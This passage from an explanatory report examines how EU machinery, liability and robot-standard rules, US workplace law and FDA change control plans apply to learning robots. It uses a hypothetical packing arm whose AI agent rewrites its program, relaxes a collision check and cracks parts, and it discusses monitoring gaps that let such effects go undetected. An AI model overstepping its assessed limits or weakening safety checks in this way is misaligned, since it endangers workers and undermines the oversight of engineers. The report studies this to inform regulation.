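| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products sold or first used after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses that it lists itself, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products still directly under it |
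| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in machinery law |

For about a year and a half, the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply without the more detailed AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational risk organisation, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them, but adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

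### What records a changed machine must keep

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence whenever someone modifies its software. A log of the versions of its safety software must cover the five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also record data on the safety-related decisions their software-based safety systems make, and this data must remain available for a year.

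These records would show that the packing program changed on a particular night, but not necessarily why the agent changed it, what it tried first, or whether more parts slipped afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues want an audit to cover both the change and its effect, which would make it more like the release record described in the previous section.

A change is easier to audit when it is made outside the network's weights. If the arm learned to slide by retraining its policy, an engineer couldn't compare the old and new versions line by line, as they could with a program, and would have to rely on tests of what each one does.

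### Who is responsible for harm

Nguyen and colleagues say that the manufacturer, the operator or the mechanism that changed the robot might be responsible. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, rules out the mechanism, because only people and organisations can be liable. Under the directive, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

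The directive treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within its control. If the manufacturer maintained an agent built into the packing arm, and the agent's new program injured a worker, the manufacturer could hardly defend itself by arguing that the program was written after the sale.

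A factory that installed its own agent is in a different position, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use, can be liable as its manufacturer. For machinery, the directive uses the safety rules' definition of a substantial modification, so the same four conditions affect both who must reassess the arm and who may be liable. For a smaller change, responsibility may depend on national law and on the contract between the factory and its supplier.

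A court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. So a factory that deletes its safety records after the one year it is required to keep them could lose the evidence that its robot arm had worked properly.

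The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the factory couldn't use it to recover the cost of cracked parts. But if a cracked part later injured a customer, the part could count as the defective product, and its manufacturer could be liable regardless of what the robot's records showed.

### What the robot standards add

Standards turn general legal requirements into technical ones. They are usually voluntary, but a product that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised for a law is presumed to comply with that law. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* show that in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first list of recognised standards under the Machinery Regulation.

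The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot application, which includes the gripper, the parts being handled and the surrounding cell. Part 2 relies on a risk assessment of that particular application, so a factory that changes the gripper or the way the arm moves has to check whether the assessment still holds and revise anything that doesn't. This applies even if the arm itself is certified, because the tool it holds can still be dangerous.

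This works well when an engineer changes the application twice a year, but it is less clear how to apply it to an agent that tries 86 ideas in an afternoon. The practical answer is probably to assess the limits within which the agent may experiment, then reassess only if it needs to go beyond them.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, note that the ISO standards cover what a robot does physically, such as how hard it hits something and how it stops. The standards include no test of whether a robot can recognise that a task is outside its authority.

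Walking robots need separate rules because many of them fall over if they lose power, so an ordinary emergency stop can create a hazard. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. In September 2026, Eide and Holt listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which the requirements can still change considerably.

### Duties in the United States and China

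US workplace law puts the main duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and specific rules cover matters such as machine guards and cutting the power during maintenance. These duties don't depend on who changed the machine or whether anyone planned the change. If a new program lets a robot packing arm reach over its safety fence, the employer has to deal with the hazard.

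This avoids the question of what counts as a substantial modification, but gives the employer less guidance on when to reassess. Inspectors can use standards such as R15.06, the US robot standard based on ISO 10218, as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

A 2009 EU directive on work equipment also requires employers to arrange special inspections after events that could make equipment unsafe, including modifications. A change too small to count under the Machinery Regulation can still require such an inspection.

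China's industry ministry set up a committee in late 2025 to develop standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. The committee could produce common tests for learning robots, but its standards would not by themselves legally require anyone to reassess a robot after it changes.

### Approving a plan for change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning. If every retrained model needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated models in use. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

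The plan has three parts, which could be adapted to the packing arm:

| Part of the plan | Medical example | Packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes the manufacturer may make | Retrain a model to read images from a new scanner | Adjust paths, grasp points and speeds within set limits |
| How it will develop, test and release them | Reach a set accuracy on images kept out of training | Pack a set number of test boxes, measure the forces and repeat the arm's other jobs |
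| What the benefits and risks are | Fewer missed tumours, but perhaps more false alarms | Faster packing, but perhaps harder contact with the box |

The plan suits changes that are easy to describe and measure, such as a faster path, for which the manufacturer can state a maximum speed and stopping distance in advance.

Such a plan suits a robot less well when testing depends on the robot's surroundings. A medical manufacturer can often test each new model on the same stored images. But stored video of the packing arm lowering a part can't show what would have happened if the arm had slid it, so each new method needs fresh trials. Results from the manufacturer's laboratory also may not hold in a factory with softer boxes, so the factory would have to run some of the tests itself, and the plan would have to specify which ones.

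The greatest difficulty is that a robot may find a method that nobody thought to put in the plan. The plan could limit effects such as contact force instead of listing methods, which would cover sliding without naming it. But if the plan left out impacts, it would also allow the arm to drop parts from 20 cm.

The Machinery Regulation could accommodate such plans because it exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw. The FDA reviews a medical device's plan before approving it, but the manufacturer of an ordinary packing arm can usually assess its own machine. A vague sentence such as "the arm may improve its program" shouldn't be enough for the exemption, since the manufacturer must also have assessed the foreseeable hazards. Without an outside reviewer, a missing assessment might go unnoticed until after an accident.

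### Proposals for continuous compliance

Another approach is to keep checking whether a robot still resembles the one that passed. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, define compliance as a distance:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

S(t) is the robot's state at time t, and B is the range of states that the certificate covers. The distance from S(t) to B is zero while the robot stays within that range. If the distance exceeds an agreed margin, the robot may lose some of its permissions or need a new evaluation.

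Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance as a single number. Engineers would instead monitor several indicators, including the software's behaviour, the results of the work and the surroundings. If the surroundings change, the robot should be recertified for the new conditions, because its old certificate no longer describes where it works. For a robot that keeps learning, Eide and Holt suggest measuring the distance from a set of changes approved in advance, and they compare this with the FDA's plans.

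The distance depends on which indicators the engineers choose. If they monitor the packing arm's speed, gripper force and success rate but not how hard the parts land, the distance could stay at zero while the arm cracks 12 parts a day. A better method could also produce a large distance just because it is different. The distance is therefore more useful for deciding when to reassess a robot than for deciding whether it is safe.

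The earlier *ARC* proposal would limit a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. Each permission would cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. The proposal has five levels of autonomy above remote control. A robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through approved updates, could reach the fourth level. A robot that learns on site could reach the third. A robot that learns from a whole fleet could reach only the second, unless each site approves the updates.

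Eide and Holt suggest that a robot working around people in a hospital or care home should complete at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it reaches the third level. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. But a robot with one intervention in that time could still have a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, at 95% confidence, nearly five times the limit. If a worker had to attend to each of the packing arm's 40 failed boxes a day, the arm would need about 960 interventions in 400 hours.

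Eide and Holt describe these thresholds as unvalidated proposals. Their company, Wybe Labs, develops the certification scheme that the proposals rely on. Tying permission to the way a robot learns is still useful, because it gives a factory a reason to add an approval step between learning and use.

### Three changes to the packing arm

The table applies the Machinery Regulation's test to three changes, assuming that the factory makes the change and that the arm has no learning system with a safety function. The answers are an interpretation, because they depend on the particular machine and there is no practice under the regulation to go by yet.

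| Change | Probably no new legal assessment | Probably a new legal assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A faster motion | The speed stays within the limit that the manufacturer assessed | The arm can no longer stop in time, so the factory has to add a scanner and connect it to the safety controls |
| A new grasp, used to slide parts in | The arm works behind a fence, and its collision check protects only equipment | People work within reach, and relaxing the check means adding another device to protect them |
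| A new tool, such as a suction cup | The manufacturer listed the tool as an option and assessed it | The tool can drop parts on someone if it loses vacuum, so the factory has to link a pressure sensor to the safety stop |

The faster motion is the easiest to judge because the relevant quantities can be measured. With the same braking force, an arm moving 20% faster needs 44% more distance to stop. If the factory can allow for that distance by moving a fixed fence back, it may not have to alter the safety controls, and the change may not count as substantial.

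The agent may not relax the collision check for the slide if doing so could create a hazard for people, so the safety engineer first has to establish what the check was for. Behind a fence, the slide probably needs only a review of the existing risk assessment.

The new tool is the most likely of the three to need a fresh legal assessment, especially if the robot designed it, because the manufacturer probably did not foresee its shape, its weight or how it could fail. For an ordinary robot arm, the factory could usually do that assessment itself, but it would then count as the manufacturer of the modified machine.

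Dropping the parts from 20 cm would probably not require a new assessment. The drop harms the factory's customers, but the test concerns the safety of the machine, and a part falling behind the fence endangers nobody.
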